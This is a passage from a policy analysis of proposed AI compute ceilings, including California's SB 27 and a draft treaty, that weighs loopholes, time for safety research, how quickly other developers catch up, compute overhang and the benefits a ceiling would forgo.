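With a six-month wait, the small model outperforms one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP if g is more than 4. To outperform one trained with 10^26, g would have to be more than 100, which is higher than any estimate described earlier. The exemption is therefore a serious gap for models slightly above the threshold and a smaller one for the largest models. Anthropic's disclosure that many of its 2026 models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP makes the first case more relevant. A company could also train the small model specifically for AI research, in which case it would only need to match the large one at that.

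Lifland and colleagues identify two other ways to get around the bill. Only spending on models above 10^25 counts towards the $1 billion, so a company that did most of its research with smaller models might escape the cap altogether. A start-up could also use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and its work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then buy the results or the start-up itself.

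They recommend removing or revising the exemption. This would place little burden on small companies, since the limits would still apply only to very large developers. It would also make the rule depend less on compute as a proxy for capability. The bill could still use 10^25 to help determine which developers it covers, where errors matter less, but no longer to determine which work it forbids.

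Measurements of algorithmic progress are good evidence that capability can keep rising under a fixed compute ceiling. There is hardly any evidence of how much faster it would rise if the ceiling left developers nothing else to work on. A ceiling on pretraining loss has the same problem. Research limits like those in the draft treaty might help, but progress is uneven, and inspectors might get little warning of a large advance. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

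### Time for safety research

The strongest reason for a ceiling is that safety researchers may need more time. Scher and colleagues would lift their ceiling after the field had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Nobody knows how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, and the effect presumably depends on how researchers use the time.

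*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without changing when capabilities arrive. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point.

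In this model, almost all the benefit comes from doing more safety research rather than from slowing capabilities. That favors SB 27's power to require a minimum amount of safety compute over its cap on research. But Gan's regulator can delay each capability only by a limited amount, so we can infer little from the result about a halt lasting decades. The percentages also depend on how much an extra unit of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. If the hardest safety problems take years of human thought, adding compute will not adequately replace that time.

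Larsen and Dean hope to gain a year and use it to establish a more durable arrangement, such as an international agreement. That may be a better use of a short delay than hoping for a scientific breakthrough, but it makes the ceiling's value depend on diplomacy.

### How quickly others catch up

If only some developers obey a ceiling, the others can overtake them. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough measure of how long that might take. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues had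 guessed that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

If a ceiling froze the leading companies at today's level and other developers kept up their pace, anyone could download an equally capable model in three to seven months. A limit on training would not restrict how people used that model, and its developer could not recall the weights after releasing them.

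The followers might slow down too, however. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If losing that help halved the followers' speed, a three-month lag would take six months to close, and a seven-month lag would take 14. No one has measured how much the followers depend on the leaders. The lag also compares only public models, so it understates the lead of companies with stronger unreleased models.

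In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies were capped at using 15 percent of their compute for research while Chinese companies used 64 percent, the American total would still be about twice the Chinese one. But if five American companies shared the compute equally and China pooled all of its own, each American company would have less than half as much as the Chinese project. Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls on chips fail. By contrast, a ceiling on the size of training runs would prevent American companies from using their extra chips to train larger models.

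Whether a ceiling reduces risk depends on how likely it is to hold and what happens if it fails. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without a ceiling and 6 percent if the ceiling holds long enough for safety research to catch up. If it fails and less careful developers take the lead, the chance is 12 percent. The ceiling then reduces the risk only if its chance of holding exceeds (12 − 10) / (12 − 6), or one in three. A national ceiling that needs to last two years would probably fall short of that if trailing developers catch up in months. An agreement between the United States and China has a better chance of holding, though Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years.

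### When the limits lift

Under a ceiling on compute, unused chips can build up, which researchers call a compute overhang, much as unused methods can build up under a limit on loss. Suppose a government limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP for three years, while the largest run that companies could afford grows fourfold a year from that level. When the limit ends, a company could train a model with 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 64 times the old maximum. Without the ceiling, developers would have built models of intermediate size, and testers could have learned from each.

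The draft treaty would allow an overhang to build up, because factories could keep making AI chips for permitted uses. Stopping production would prevent the overhang but leave fewer chips for running existing models. SB 27 would create a smaller overhang. If California lifted a 15 percent cap, Larsen and Dean's sample company could immediately return to 64 percent, giving its researchers about four times as much compute.

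Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and later resume it from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to a gradual slowdown. His objection to a halt is a strategic judgement, and the history of AI offers no good test of it. The closest case may be the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, but the capability indexes showed no matching jump.

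A government could reduce the danger by raising the ceiling in steps. Three fourfold increases, with time for testing after each, would use up the 64-fold overhang in the example. This works only if the government is still in control when the ceiling ends. If the agreement collapses because one country withdraws, that country's rivals will want to use all their chips at once.

### Lost benefits

A ceiling would mean forgoing some medicines, software and other benefits, a loss that is very hard to estimate because the models that would have produced them would not exist. Scher and colleagues try to limit this loss by letting people keep using existing models and exempting research on particular applications. They also concede that tracking chips and researchers would create openings for authoritarian abuse, but they expect power to become more concentrated if a private company builds superintelligence.

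SB 27 might leave customers better off in the short run. When Larsen and Dean move their sample company's compute away from capability research, the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. People would get more use out of current models and wait longer for better ones. Gan finds that whether compute for safety should come from customers or from research depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology. If they would gain a great deal, taking compute from them now does less harm than delaying the research.

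The benefits lost under a ceiling could include protection against cyberattacks. The best closed models are six to seven months ahead of open-weight models in cybersecurity, so companies can give trusted defenders early access to find and fix software flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. A national ceiling would stop the leading models from improving while open-weight models caught up, and defenders would lose that head start. An international ceiling that also bound open-weight developers could preserve it.
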